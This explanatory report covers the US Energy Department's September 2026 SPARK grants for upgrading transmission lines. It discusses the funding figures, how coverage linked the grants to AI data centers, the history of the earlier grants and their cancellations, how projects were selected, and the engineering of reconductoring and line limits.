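# The US Energy Department's September 2026 grants for upgrading the power grid

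## What the Energy Department announced

On September 24, 2026, the US Department of Energy announced that it intends to help pay for 31 projects that upgrade the electric power grid in 26 states. The grants are part of a program called Speed to Power through Accelerated Reconductoring and other Key Advanced Transmission Technology Upgrades (SPARK). The program covers transmission lines, which carry bulk power at high voltage between power plants, regions and large users. A new long-distance line in the United States can take a decade or more to plan, permit and build. The department gave preference to projects that recipients can carry out quickly, most of them on existing lines.

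Energy Secretary Chris Wright promoted the grants that day in Allentown, Pennsylvania, at a facility of PPL Corp., an electric utility that serves the eastern part of the state. PPL, one of the recipients, said it would get $71.5 million to modernize an existing line across about 30 miles of northern Pennsylvania (Levy and Daly, 2026, *Energy Department will spend $2 billion to squeeze more electricity*, Associated Press). Wright told reporters that work should begin right away, and he hoped some of the improvements would be in place before winter, when extreme weather can drive up demand and prices.

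*Energy Department Announces Speed to Power Investments Across 26 States* (2026), the Department of Energy's press release from that morning, gives the main figures. The department plans to contribute $1.9 billion and expects the recipients to add $3.35 billion. The recipients are to use this money to reconductor or rebuild more than 1,500 miles of transmission line. Reconductoring replaces a line's wires with ones that carry more power, usually on the same towers, while rebuilding normally replaces the towers too. The recipients are also to install grid-enhancing technologies (GETs), which are sensors, devices and software that let operators use existing lines more fully, across nearly 21,000 miles. The department expects all this work to make over 23 gigawatts of additional capacity available, and to improve reliability and lower electricity costs for about 100 million people.

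An inspector could count the miles of new wire, but the 23 gigawatts and the 100 million people are forecasts. The department gave the gigawatts as a single total for both kinds of work, and the mileage is a poor guide to how that total divides. GETs cover about fourteen times as many miles as the new wires, but a sensor and a new set of wires can add very different amounts of capacity to a line. The 100 million people are nearly three in ten Americans, but that figure doesn't measure how much each of them gains. An upgrade that cut every bill in a large region by a few cents a month would count as benefiting millions of people.

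### Where the $5.25 billion comes from

Some press coverage gave a much larger sum than $1.9 billion. The headline of Amir (2026), *US government reveals $5.25 billion spending on boosting national grid*, on the technology site TechRadar, presented the whole $5.25 billion as government spending. The headline of Mishra (2026), *US DoE plans to invest $5.25bn in 31 electricity grid upgrades*, in the trade publication Power Technology, did much the same.

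The $5.25 billion combines $1.9 billion in federal money with $3.35 billion from the recipients. The federal government would supply about 36 cents of each dollar, and the recipients must provide the other 64 cents, known as the cost share. The department's wording probably added to the confusion, because it wrote that the projects "will receive $5.25 billion in total", as if it were all federal money. TechRadar clarified this in the line beneath its headline, which gives the federal part as nearly $2 billion. Levy and Daly led with the federal figure, as did *Advanced transmission projects get $1.9B in DOE funding* (Howland, 2026) in the trade outlet Utility Dive.

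The department had invited applications for about $1.9 billion six months earlier, when it published *Energy Department Announces $1.9B Investment in Critical Grid Infrastructure* (2026). The September selections divide up that same money, which Congress provided in the 2021 infrastructure law, under President Biden.

The department had not yet committed the money to anyone. It announced an "intention to help fund" the projects it had selected, and it still had to negotiate an agreement with each recipient. Two weeks later, *US DoE selects Three Corners Connector for SPARK programme* (Pattanaik, 2026) described one of the selected projects as entering negotiations for "potential funding". On its web page for the program, the department says it expects to make the awards between October 2026 and January 2027.

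A project selected for negotiations may not receive an award. When the Department of Energy (2026) listed research grants under a separate program in March, it warned that selection for negotiations "is not a commitment by DOE to issue an award or provide funding". That notice does not govern SPARK, but the cautious wording used for the September selections is consistent with the same practice. A recipient and the department may still change a project's scope or budget, or fail to reach an agreement. The totals for money, miles and gigawatts are therefore planned figures that depend on all 31 negotiations succeeding.

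### How the grants came to be about AI

TechRadar wrote in its headline that the spending was "to help power new AI data centers" and filed the article under AI. A reader who saw only the headline would think the 31 projects were a data center program.

In the Associated Press, Levy and Daly drew the connection more loosely, presenting the grants as part of the Trump administration's effort to avoid blackouts while artificial intelligence pushes up demand for electricity. *The Energy Department to spend nearly $2 billion to squeeze more power* (Daly, 2026), an earlier version of the same report that Fortune carried, also gives as background that data centers are being built faster than power plants. PPL's territory fits that description well. The utility says that two data centers came online there in 2026 and that six more are under construction. It says enough others are in advanced planning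 that its peak demand could be five times as high by 2032.

The department itself did not mention data centers or AI that day in its summary of the projects or in the statements it quoted from Wright and from Catherine Jereza, the assistant secretary who heads its Office of Electricity. Jereza came closest when she referred to powering "the next generation of economic growth". The announcement's headline promised lower electricity costs and better reliability. The March invitation to applicants cited rising electricity demand but did not attribute it to any industry.

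The Department of Energy's program page says that one of the three categories in which applicants could compete favors transmission systems that help the development of "new large loads". A load is anything that draws power from the grid, and a large load is a single customer that may draw as much as a town. Data centers are the large loads utilities now talk about most, though a steel mill or a chemical plant would also qualify.

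Elsewhere the department makes the link to AI explicitly. SPARK is part of a wider initiative, Speed to Power, which the Office of Electricity started in September 2025 to speed up large transmission and generation projects. The Department of Energy's *Speed to Power* page has "to Win the AI Race" in its subtitle. The launch announcement, *Energy Department Launches Speed to Power Initiative, Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects*, quotes Wright on "fueling AI and data center development" while also meeting the needs of homes and businesses. The department's web page for the data center industry, *Powering America’s AI Future*, also lists SPARK among the department's measures to strengthen the grid.

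TechRadar was therefore right about the policy behind the grants but went too far in describing the grants themselves. The department said it looked for applications that addressed speed, the ability to move more power between areas, reliability and the cost to consumers. It did not list serving data centers as a criterion. A transmission line also serves everyone who draws power from the network it feeds. A line that a utility upgrades for data centers also supplies nearby houses, and a line it upgrades because the equipment is old and failing may have room for a data center.

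### Making power and moving it

Officials and reporters described the 23 gigawatts differently. The department's release called it "electricity capacity", while Jereza and Utility Dive called it "grid capacity". Levy and Daly wrote that the projects would produce the capacity, and compared it with the needs of 16 million homes. Replacing wires and installing sensors helps move electricity but doesn't generate any, though a reader could easily conclude from these descriptions that the money will build power plants.

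A power grid has three stages: generation, transmission and distribution. Power plants generate electricity by burning gas or coal, splitting uranium, or capturing wind, sunlight or falling water. Transformers near the plant raise the voltage, often to several hundred thousand volts, and transmission lines carry the power over long distances. High voltage makes this economical because it reduces the energy lost as heat. Sending the same power at ten times the voltage takes a tenth of the current, and because the heat lost in a wire grows with the square of the current, the loss falls to a hundredth. Near the place of use, transformers in a substation lower the voltage, and thinner distribution lines carry the power to homes and shops. Very large customers, including many big data centers, connect directly to the transmission lines. The SPARK projects mainly concern transmission.

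Power is the rate at which electricity flows at a given moment, measured in watts. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW). Energy is the amount that flows over a period of time, which household meters measure in kilowatt-hours (kWh). A heater that draws 1.5 kilowatts uses 3 kWh in two hours. A data center that draws a steady 100 MW uses 2.4 million kWh in a day.

The 23 gigawatts is the maximum additional power the lines can carry at any moment. It doesn't indicate how much additional energy will reach customers in a year, because that depends on how many hours the lines run above their old limits. When demand is low, such as on a mild night, the extra capacity goes unused.

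Grid operators have to match generation with use from second to second because the wires store no electricity. They want to use the cheapest plants first, but limits on the lines often prevent this. For example, a city might need 1,000 MW on a hot afternoon when the only line from a region with cheap plants can safely carry 600 MW. Plants in or near the city then have to supply the other 400 MW, whatever they cost to run. If the line's owner raises the limit to 800 MW, the city can get another 200 MW from the cheap plants without any new generating capacity.

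Engineers call the limit in this example the transfer capacity, the most power that a line or group of lines can safely move from one area to another. Raising it helps the city only if the distant plants have 200 MW to spare, which they will not on an afternoon when their own region needs everything they make. Building another cheap plant at the far end of the 600 MW line would add nothing to the city's supply if that line were already full. A grid can be short of plants or lines, and the SPARK upgrades mostly address the shortage of lines.

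Congestion is the industry's term for what happens when a power line reaches its limit and cheaper power cannot reach the customers who would use it. More expensive plants on the customers' side of the line run instead, and those customers pay for them.

### What a household bill pays for

A change to a distant power line could affect a household's electricity bill mainly through congestion. Levy and Daly reported that bills are rising faster than inflation in many parts of the country, and that people in some areas blame data centers. The department says the 31 projects will lower costs, but whether they do depends on the part of the bill.

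The energy part of the bill covers the fuel and running costs of power plants and, in some regions, payments that keep plants ready for the hours of highest demand. It also includes the cost of congestion, which comes from running a more expensive plant in place of a cheaper one. The wires part covers building and maintaining transmission and local distribution lines, plus the return that regulators allow a utility's investors on their money. The rest is taxes, a fixed fee for metering and billing, and charges for public programs such as help for low-income customers. Some states require utilities to list these parts separately. In others, a single company generates the power and owns the wires, and the customer may see little more than one price per kilowatt-hour.

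A grid upgrade can lower the energy part of a customer's bill while raising the wires part. A hypothetical household that uses 900 kWh a month and pays 10 cents per kWh for energy, 6 cents for wires and 2 cents for everything else has a monthly bill of $162. If an upgrade relieves congestion and lowers the energy price by 2 percent, the household saves $1.80 a month. If the utility also raises the wires price by 2 percent to recover its share of the upgrade's cost, the household pays $1.08 more, leaving a net saving of 72 cents. With a smaller fall in the energy price or a more expensive project, the bill could go up. A federal grant helps the customer to the extent that it replaces money the utility would otherwise have collected through the wires charge.

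The same calculation applies to a data center on a far larger scale, but a new data center can also use up the capacity that an upgrade creates. The line may then be as full as it was before, and the households beyond it may see little of the cheaper power. The value of the grants therefore depends on how an existing line can carry more power and who benefits when it does.

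## How the grants are awarded

The 2021 infrastructure law that pays for SPARK provided up to $10.5 billion over five years for competitive grid grants, and the Energy Department set up the Grid Resilience and Innovation Partnerships (GRIP) program to distribute them. Applicants propose projects and officials choose among them, so no state or utility is entitled to a share. Congress split the money into $2.5 billion to help utilities and other companies protect the grid from storms, wildfires and similar hazards, $3 billion for smart grid technology, and $5 billion for innovative projects led mainly by public bodies, according to Power Magazine's *$2.2B for 13 GW of New Transmission Capacity* (2024).

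The department ran two rounds under President Biden. It picked 58 projects for up to $3.5 billion in October 2023, eight more for $2.2 billion in August 2024, and a final group in October 2024. In all, it legally committed $7.06 billion to 105 projects, according to Latitude Media's *Does new SPARK grid funding mean that the dust is settling* (2026). In March 2026 the Trump administration opened the third round and renamed it SPARK.

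The program's purpose narrowed when it was renamed SPARK. The earlier rounds had concentrated on extreme weather, renewable energy and equipment close to the customer. SPARK is mainly for getting more power through existing lines, and the department refused to consider projects that include wind or solar generation. SPARK does still pay for some of the same work as the earlier rounds, including two techniques covered by a $600 million grant to California, one of the largest of August 2024. That grant was partly for putting advanced wires on more than 100 miles of line and adjusting line limits to the weather. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's $7.6 Billion Energy Cuts Hit California Grid Upgrade* (2025) reported that the grant was on the department's list of cancellations in October 2025.

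### What became of the earlier grants

The department began reviewing its existing awards case by case in May 2025. That October it announced it was ending 321 awards, which supported 223 energy projects of all kinds. GRIP recipients received cancellation notices for more than $2 billion in awards.

The department said the terminated awards had failed to meet its standards for taxpayer investment. *Trump is blocking billions of dollars of grants*, an August 2026 Canary Media article by St. John, reports that all of them were tied to states that voted for Kamala Harris in 2024. A department spokesperson denied that politics had played a part. But a department lawyer had told a court that no programmatic, legal, cost or performance factor explained any of the October terminations. That statement is hard to reconcile with the denial, and the lawyer had little reason to make it unless it was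 true.

Some of the cancellations were later reversed. A judge ordered the department to reinstate seven projects whose recipients had sued. Minnesota's commerce department said in May 2026 that the Energy Department would honor a $464 million grant for lines between two Midwestern grid operators, though the money had still not arrived when St. John wrote. Portland General Electric in Oregon learned that it might get back a $50 million grant, but was weighing whether to accept it because the department's demands could change again. The Wisconsin utility Alliant Energy gave up its own $50 million grant in April and moved much of the work into a ten-year plan with no set timeline. California's line upgrade remained canceled, and the department had paid nothing toward it.

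Many other grants stalled without being formally canceled. Emlyn Bottomley, a consultant who tracks federal spending, counted about $11.4 billion that the department had obligated to grid infrastructure and resilience, a category that includes GRIP. Bottomley found that the department had canceled only $400 million of this outright, but considered another $9.1 billion at risk because payments had stalled or deadlines had shortened. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, however, told Congress in April that over 80 percent of recipients had heard that their awards could proceed, some with changes. His figure covered the whole department, and recipients with permission to proceed may still be waiting for money.

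SPARK appears to draw on GRIP funds that the Biden administration never obligated, rather than on money from canceled awards. Latitude Media reported this in the spring, adding that the department had not officially de-obligated any of the canceled GRIP awards, which means that money was still committed to the original recipients. The totals fit this account, since $10.5 billion less $7.06 billion leaves $3.44 billion, well above the $1.9 billion in SPARK. The cancellations still matter to the new recipients because they now depend on the same department to sign agreements and pay bills.

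### Who could apply, and for how much

The rules are in the funding notice, the Department of Energy's *Speed to Power through Accelerated Reconductoring* (2026). The notice has three topic areas, which correspond to the three purposes Congress set in 2021.

| | Grid Resilience | Smart Grid | Grid Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Grid operators, line owners, power generators, storage operators, distribution companies, fuel suppliers | Companies, nonprofits, universities, state and local governments, tribes | States, groups of states, tribes, local governments, public utility commissions |
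| Federal money available | $427 million | $614 million | $862 million |
| Awards the department expected | 5 to 10 | 25 to 40 | 3 to 8 |
| Expected federal money per award | $10 million to $100 million | $10 million to $50 million | $100 million to $250 million |
| Minimum cost share | 50% (25% for small utilities) | 50% | 50% |
| Project length | Up to 48 months | Up to 48 months | Up to 48 months |

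Grid Resilience has special terms for small utilities, which the law defines as those selling no more than 4 million megawatt-hours a year, enough for about 370,000 homes using 900 kWh a month. The department must reserve 30 percent of the Grid Resilience money, or about $128 million, for these utilities, and they need to cover only a quarter of a project's cost. For a $100 million grant, a large utility would have to provide another $100 million and a small one about $33 million. No Grid Resilience recipient may get more than it spent over the previous three years on preventing or limiting disruptions, so a company that has spent little on this work can't use the program to catch up all at once.

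Under Smart Grid, an applicant could not simply replace a line's wires. The new wires had to support sensors, controls or other digital equipment.

Private utilities could not lead a Grid Innovation application, although this topic area had the most money and the largest awards. They could take part as subrecipients, which receive money through the lead applicant, according to *DOE Releases $1.9 Billion Funding Opportunity for Grid Upgrades and Expansion* (McDonald, Hantson and colleagues, 2026), written for clients of the law firm Holland & Knight. The restriction on lead applicants helps explain why state agencies, which own few power lines, are among the largest recipients of SPARK money.

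The department also restricted where the cost share could come from. Recipients can't use other federal grants, the department's own loans, or money they have already pledged to match another federal award, but they can borrow privately. Recipients pledged $3.35 billion, about $1.45 billion more than a 50 percent share would have required.

### How the department chose

The department issued the notice on March 12, 2026. Applicants first had to send in a concept paper of up to six pages by April 2. The department then encouraged or discouraged each of them from submitting a full application, which was due on May 20. (Its program page still lists earlier dates for these steps, including a May 5 application deadline.)

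Officials planned to answer the concept papers by the end of April, which left applicants about three weeks to act on the response. Latitude Media reported that earlier GRIP rounds had allowed up to four months between concept paper and application, and that the first round drew more than 700 concept papers. One former department official called the new timetable "literally insane". A short deadline favors applicants who already have engineering studies and a budget, and some of them may have been planning to do the work anyway.

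Every applicant had to state how much power could move across its part of the grid before and after the project, and support the figures with engineering models or performance data. The department sought increases of at least 50 percent from physical upgrades such as new wires and at least 25 percent from software and other operational changes. Projects below those levels could still qualify by showing benefits such as fewer outages or a payback period of ten years or less.

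Reviewers then scored the applications in four categories. Technical approach and impact was worth 40 percent of the total, and financial viability, management and the work plan were worth 20 percent each. Within each category, reviewers gave equal weight to a set of narrower questions. Whether the project would lower costs for customers was one of nine questions under technical approach and impact, so it was worth about 4 percent of the total. Whether the project needed the department's money was one of eight under financial viability, worth 2.5 percent, so an application could score very well even if the utility would have paid for the project without a grant.

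The highest scores did not guarantee selection, because the official making the final choice could consider other factors, including the geographic spread of the awards, the use of American steel and whether a project advanced "the Administration's policy priorities". After the cancellations of October 2025, applicants in Democratic states had reason to worry about that last factor. But at least one of the largest selections went to Colorado, which voted for Harris.

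### The projects it selected

The department expected to make at least 33 awards but selected 31, averaging about $61 million each in federal money. Neither its announcement nor its program page lists the recipients, so the table below relies on what recipients, state officials and the department have said about individual projects.

| Recipient | Where | Work | Federal money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies in Colorado and Oklahoma | Colorado, Oklahoma | Links between regional grids | About $500 million together (estimate) |
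| State of Indiana | Indiana | Upgrade where two regional grids meet | $175 million |
| Public Utilities Commission of Ohio | Ohio | Advanced technology on existing lines | $137 million |
| Tennessee Valley Authority | Tennessee, Alabama, North Carolina | New wires and grid-management technology on about 125 miles of line | About $80 million |
| PPL | Pennsylvania | Modernization of about 30 miles of line | $71.5 million |

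The Ohio figure is half the size of the federal grant that the governor's office announced in *DeWine Announces $273 Million U.S. DOE Grant to Upgrade Ohio's Electric Grid* (2026). The office said that $137 million of the grant would go to the utilities commission. The $273 million is probably the full cost of the project, including the recipients' own half, because $137 million is almost exactly half of it and a $273 million grant would be above the range the department gave for its largest awards.

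The Colorado and Oklahoma estimate depends on that reading. Levy and Daly reported that agencies in Colorado, Indiana, Ohio and Oklahoma together received $810 million. Subtracting $175 million for Indiana and $137 million for Ohio leaves $498 million for Colorado and Oklahoma, or nearly two awards of $250 million, the top of the range. The four states have about 43 percent of the federal money. If each has one project, the other 27 projects average about $40 million.

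The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, is closer to that average. Its SPARK project would cost a total of $159.7 million, and the federal government would pay half. The department expects the work to add about 1,900 MW of transmission capacity.

### The Indiana project

Indiana's grant is for a place where two regional grids meet. Regional grid operators run the transmission network and wholesale power market across several states, usually without owning the lines. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator covers most of Indiana, while PJM Interconnection covers other parts of the state and extends east to the Atlantic coast. Each operator plans and dispatches mainly for its own territory, so the connections between them can become a bottleneck even when one side has spare power.

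Federal officials called the Indiana connection a "choke point" and said the work would add between 2,000 and 4,000 MW of transfer capacity, according to 96.3XKE's *Indiana getting federally funded $175 million for electric grid* (2026). The range is probably wide because the transfer limit between two large networks depends on which plants are running and where demand is highest. The $175 million federal grant would come to about $88 per kilowatt of added capacity at the low end of the range and about $44 at the high end. Indiana and its partners would have to contribute at least another $175 million.

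*Indiana Lands $175 Million Federal Grant for Power Grid Upgrades* (Ford, 2026) reports that state and federal officials presented the project as a way to move more electricity through Indiana and reduce congestion. The officials said only that the work could lower bills.

Federal officials said they chose Indiana because of its efforts to improve power generation (Thorp, 2026, *U.S. Department of Energy invests in improving Indiana's energy grid*). Reviewers did not score applicants on their state's generation policy, so this reason fits the administration's priorities better than it fits the formal criteria. It also makes some engineering sense, since a wider connection needs spare power to carry.

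### From selection to payment

The department and each recipient must now negotiate a cooperative agreement. Unlike an ordinary grant, which mostly leaves the work to the recipient, a cooperative agreement gives the department a share in managing the project, including the right to change its technical direction. Smart Grid and Grid Innovation recipients must also submit a cybersecurity plan before they receive any money.

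The department pays each grant in stages. A recipient does part of the work, pays for it and then asks for reimbursement of the federal share. A utility with a 50 percent cost share that spends $10 million on wires and labor would get $5 million back. At set points in the project, the department holds a go/no-go review to decide whether to continue the funding, hold it back or end it. Its listed reasons for stopping payment include insufficient progress, a lack of funding and a "change in strategic direction". The recipient can't control the last two.

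Recipients can lose their funding partway through a project. The Sacramento Municipal Utility District in California won a $50 million GRIP grant in 2023 to install smart meters and other grid devices. The department canceled the grant in October 2025, after reimbursing the utility for nearly $33 million. The utility continued the work but has received nothing for costs after that date. SPARK projects can last four years, so many recipients will still be submitting bills after the next president takes office in January 2029.

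The department said on October 13 that TVA's funding, scope and schedule depended on signed agreements and on environmental, permitting and tribal reviews. At that point, it still had until January 2027 to make the awards.

The Department of Energy made two other grid funding announcements that October, which are easy to confuse with SPARK but are separate from its $1.9 billion. On October 13, it said it would support 84 TVA transmission and distribution projects with $250 million from a separate GRIP award (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Backs Major Grid Expansion Across Eight States*, 2026). It expects these to add about 2.5 GW, on top of TVA's SPARK project. A week later, it offered states, territories and tribes about $967 million in formula grants, which are divided by a fixed rule rather than awarded by competition (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Investments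 to Strengthen America's Power Grid*, 2026).

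## How new wires raise a line's limit

The SPARK recipients plan to put new wires on more than 1,500 miles of transmission line. Temperature usually limits how much current a short line can carry. Wires sag as they heat up, and better wires can carry more current before they hang too close to the ground. Long lines usually have a different limit, which new wires may do little to raise.

### Heat and sag

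Current heats a wire and makes it longer. Because towers hold the wire at both ends, the extra length makes it sag. Even a slight lengthening causes a large drop. In a span of 300 meters, or about 1,000 feet, an ordinary steel-cored aluminum wire might hang 8 meters below its supports at its lowest point. If the wire warms by 50°C, it grows by about 25 centimeters, less than a tenth of one percent, and its lowest point drops by about another 1.6 meters.

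The National Electrical Safety Code sets minimum clearances below power lines. For a 230-kilovolt (kV) line over a road, the minimum is a little over 22 feet. If a wire hangs too low, current can jump through the air to a tree or a truck. On August 14, 2003, three 345 kV lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the lines' owner had allowed to grow too tall. Each line was carrying less than its rated current. Their power shifted onto other lines, which then failed, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity.

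Heat also damages the metal. The hard aluminum in conventional wires starts to soften permanently at a little over 90°C. Utilities therefore set a maximum temperature for each line, often between 75°C and 100°C. They then calculate the line's thermal rating, which is the current that would heat its wires to that temperature.

### From a temperature to a current

North American engineers usually do this calculation with IEEE 738, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. It rests on a simple balance. When a wire's temperature is steady, the wire loses heat exactly as fast as it gains it:

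I²R + Qsun = Qwind + Qrad

Each term is a number of watts per meter of wire. I is the current in amperes, and R is the electrical resistance of one meter of the wire in ohms, so I²R is the heat that the current produces. Qsun is the heat that the wire absorbs from sunlight. Qwind is the heat that moving air carries away, and Qrad is the heat that the wire radiates to its surroundings. Solving for the current gives:

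I = √((Qwind + Qrad − Qsun) ÷ R)

Engineers calculate all four quantities on the right with the wire at its maximum temperature. A hotter wire sheds more heat, because wind cooling increases roughly in proportion to the difference between the wire's temperature and the air's, and radiation increases even faster. But the wire's resistance also increases, by about 4 percent of its room-temperature value for every 10°C, which cancels part of the gain.

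Drake, a steel-cored aluminum wire about 28 millimeters thick, is among the most common on American transmission lines. Suppose it is at 75°C in bright sun, the air is at 25°C, and a wind of 2 feet per second blows across it. Under the standard's formulas, a moderately weathered wire loses 68.5 watts per meter to the wind and 17.0 through radiation, and gains 14.1 from the sun. The current can therefore add 71.4 watts per meter without raising the wire's temperature. Drake's resistance at 75°C is about 0.0000869 ohms per meter, so the current is √(71.4 ÷ 0.0000869), or about 906 amperes. Manufacturers' catalogs list 907 amperes for the same conditions.

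If the air is 40°C instead, the same wire reaches its limit at only about 730 amperes. Utilities have traditionally assumed unfavorable weather when they set ratings, so a line often has spare capacity on a cool or windy day. Operators can use that capacity if they track the weather. A wire also takes several minutes to heat up, so utilities set higher emergency ratings for short periods.

### Limits that have nothing to do with heat

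The current in a transmission line reverses direction 120 times a second, and the magnetic field around the wires resists these changes. This effect, called reactance, increases with every mile of line. On a long, heavily loaded line, reactance lowers the voltage at the far end. Utilities generally keep voltage within about 5 percent of its intended value, and a line can reach that limit well before its wires get too hot.

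Reactance also limits how much power can flow before the two ends of a line fall out of step. All the generators on a connected grid turn in the same rhythm, and power flows from the end of a line that is slightly ahead to the end that is slightly behind. If resistance and some smaller effects are left out, the flow is:

P = (V₁ × V₂ ÷ X) × sin δ

P is the power, V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the two ends, X is the line's reactance in ohms, and δ is the angle by which one end lags the other. The flow peaks at an angle of 90 degrees. Beyond that, a larger angle moves less power, and the generators at the two ends fall out of sync. Operators keep the flow below a stability limit, set well under the peak, so that a sudden disturbance doesn't push the line past the peak.

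A typical 230 kV line has about 0.8 ohms of reactance per mile. A 30-mile line has 24 ohms and a theoretical peak of about 2,200 MW, far more than its wires could carry without overheating. A 200-mile line has 160 ohms and a peak of about 330 MW, which a 30 percent safety margin reduces to about 230 MW. Drake wires can already carry more than that. Replacing them would add almost nothing to the line's limit, because reactance depends mainly on the length of the line and the spacing of its wires.

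Engineers still use a rule of thumb based on a 1953 paper by H. P. St. Clair of American Electric Power. Heat usually sets the limit on lines of up to about 50 miles, voltage on lines of about 50 to 200 miles, and stability on longer ones. Equipment that supports the voltage can extend these distances.

The grid as a whole imposes a further limit. North American reliability standards require operators to run the grid so that it can survive losing any one major element, such as a line, transformer or generator. Suppose two identical lines, each rated at 360 MW, connect a city to a group of power plants. Together they could carry 720 MW, but if one failed, the other would have to carry it all. Leaving aside short-term emergency ratings, the operator can therefore send a total of only 360 MW across both lines.

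Suppose the utility puts new wires on one of these lines and raises its rating to 680 MW. The city gains nothing, because the upgraded line might fail and the other can still carry only 360 MW. The limit rises to 680 MW only when both lines have new wires. A project's benefit therefore depends on the lines around it, so engineers can't calculate a region's gain by adding up the gains on individual lines.

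### What the new wires are made of

The conventional wire on American transmission lines has strands of hard aluminum around a core of steel strands. The aluminum carries nearly all the current. Both metals share the tension, but aluminum expands about twice as much as steel when heated. At high temperatures, the aluminum goes slack and the core holds up the wire almost alone, so the sag then depends mainly on how much the core expands.

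Manufacturers have improved both parts. Some wires use annealed aluminum, which the manufacturer has softened with heat, so high temperatures can't weaken it further. It also conducts slightly better than hard aluminum. But it adds little strength, so the core must carry most of the load. Other wires replace the steel core with carbon fibers set in resin, which are lighter than steel and hardly expand when heated.

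| Wire | Core | Typical maximum temperature in normal use | How much 300 meters of core grows when heated by 100°C | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional steel-cored aluminum (ACSR) | Steel | 75–100°C | About 35 cm | Sags, and its aluminum softens |
| Annealed aluminum on steel (ACSS) | Steel | 200–250°C | About 35 cm | Needs room to sag at high temperatures |
| Annealed aluminum on a carbon composite | Carbon fiber in resin | About 180°C | About 5 cm | Price, and a core that can crack if bent sharply |
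| Heat-resistant aluminum on a metal composite (ACCR) | Ceramic fiber in aluminum | About 210°C | About 19 cm | Very high price |

Carbon-core wire typically costs two to four times as much as conventional wire of the same thickness. It can still be cheaper overall, because the wire is only part of a line's cost and a wire that sags less may let the utility keep its towers. But carbon cores stretch more easily than steel, so some of these wires sag more than steel-core wire under heavy ice.

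In a webinar for SPARK applicants, the Department of Energy put reconductoring with advanced conductors first on its list of priority investments. Many engineers use the term "advanced conductors" only for wires with composite cores, while others include wires with annealed aluminum around a steel core, which utilities have used for decades.

### How much more power gets through

A transmission line normally carries power on three sets of wires, and its capacity is:

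P = √3 × V × I

V is the voltage between any two of the three sets, and I is the current in each. The result is in volt-amperes, a million of which make one megavolt-ampere (MVA). One MVA delivers 1 MW when voltage and current rise and fall exactly together, and slightly less in practice.

At 230 kV, 900 amperes gives about 358.5 MVA, and 1,700 amperes gives about 677 MVA, which is 89 percent more. The lower current is just under Drake's limit of 907 amperes, but the higher one requires a better wire. One carbon-core wire of the same thickness as Drake contains about 28 percent more aluminum, because its core is thinner and its wedge-shaped strands leave almost no gaps. In the same weather as before, the heat balance gives about 1,700 amperes for this wire at 165°C, which is 15°C below its maximum of 180°C. It can carry this much because it can run 90°C hotter than Drake, and the extra aluminum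 keeps its resistance at 165°C about the same as Drake's at 75°C.

Whether new wires double a line's capacity depends heavily on how hot the old ones were allowed to run. Many utilities already let conventional wires reach 100°C. At that temperature, the conventional Drake wire carries about 1,120 amperes, so replacing it with one that carries 1,700 amperes would raise capacity by only 52 percent, just above the 50 percent increase that the department sought from physical upgrades.

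PPL, the Pennsylvania utility, has used the steel-cored version of this upgrade. In a state filing, PPL Electric describes a 230 kV line between Pennsylvania and New Jersey that faced a thermal overload, meaning its wires would get too hot under conditions planners must prepare for. PPL replaced the conventional wire with wire of the same size made of annealed aluminum on steel, with 1,590 kcmil (about 806 square millimeters) of aluminum. By the heat balance, conventional wire of this size carries roughly 1,400 amperes at 75°C, and the annealed version carries roughly 2,600 amperes at 200°C. A utility can use that higher capacity only if the towers are tall enough for the hot wires to sag safely.

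### What studies and finished projects show

The best-known case for large-scale reconductoring is *Accelerating transmission expansion by using advanced conductors in existing right-of-way*, a 2024 study published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. A right-of-way is the strip of land a utility may use for a line. Chojkiewicz, Paliwal and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley and GridLab, a nonprofit that advises on power grids, estimated that composite-core wires could roughly double the capacity of existing lines for less than half the cost of getting the same increase from new ones.

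The researchers then added reconductoring to a model of the US power system that finds the cheapest combination of plants and lines, and limited how quickly new lines could be built. With that limit, reconductoring supplied over 80 percent of the additional transmission capacity between zones that the country would need to get more than 90 percent of its electricity from clean sources by 2035. Federal policy has since moved away from that goal, but the finding matters for any source of power, because gas plants need room on the lines as much as wind farms do.

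The study's estimates of cost are stronger than its estimates of how much power would be delivered. Its model divides the country into zones, so it can't test whether each line would stay within its limit if a neighboring line failed, or whether a particular substation could handle the added current. The results show what reconductoring could do if most lines are suitable.

Finished projects show smaller gains in some places. EUCI's *U.S. DOE launches $1.9 billion program to add advanced technologies*, an article from a company that trains utility staff, describes two 120-mile lines in Texas that American Electric Power finished upgrading in 2015. The upgrade raised their capacity by 40 percent and required no new land. That is a useful increase for lines this long, since voltage usually starts to affect a line's limit at 50 miles.

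The Tennessee Valley Authority's SPARK project is a newer example, but it is still only a plan. It would cost $159.7 million for about 125 miles, or roughly $1.3 million per mile. That is $84 for each kilowatt of the 1,900 MW the department expects. The total covers grid-management technology as well as wires.

Many grid upgrades can be working "in a matter of months", according to a report by the Energy Systems Integration Group, an association of grid engineers, quoted by EUCI. That is realistic for sensors and software, but new wires generally take longer. PPL's projects suggest a year to 18 months of construction when towers are involved, still far less than the decade or more that a new long-distance line can take.

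### PPL's Montour project

PPL's SPARK grant is for a line around Montour County in northern Pennsylvania. PPL Electric (2026) calls the work the Montour Grid Resilience and Advanced Reconductoring Project. According to the Pennsylvania Business Report (2026), it covers 29.3 miles of an existing 230 kV corridor, and the federal share is up to $71.5 million.

PPL serves nearly 1.5 million homes and businesses, so it is too large for the program's small-utility discount and has to pay at least half the project's cost. If PPL receives the full grant, the total cost is therefore at least $143 million, or about $4.9 million per mile. The department plans to sign agreements by January 2027 and allows projects up to 48 months, so PPL could be working until about January 2031. If the project meets the department's standard for physical upgrades, it should raise capacity by at least 50 percent, which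 would add about 180 MVA to a line that starts at 358.5 MVA.

The project costs $4.9 million per mile, nearly four times as much as the Tennessee Valley Authority's. The most likely explanation is that PPL will replace many of the towers as well as the wires, despite the word "reconductoring" in the project's name. PPL has been rebuilding other 230 kV lines in the same area.

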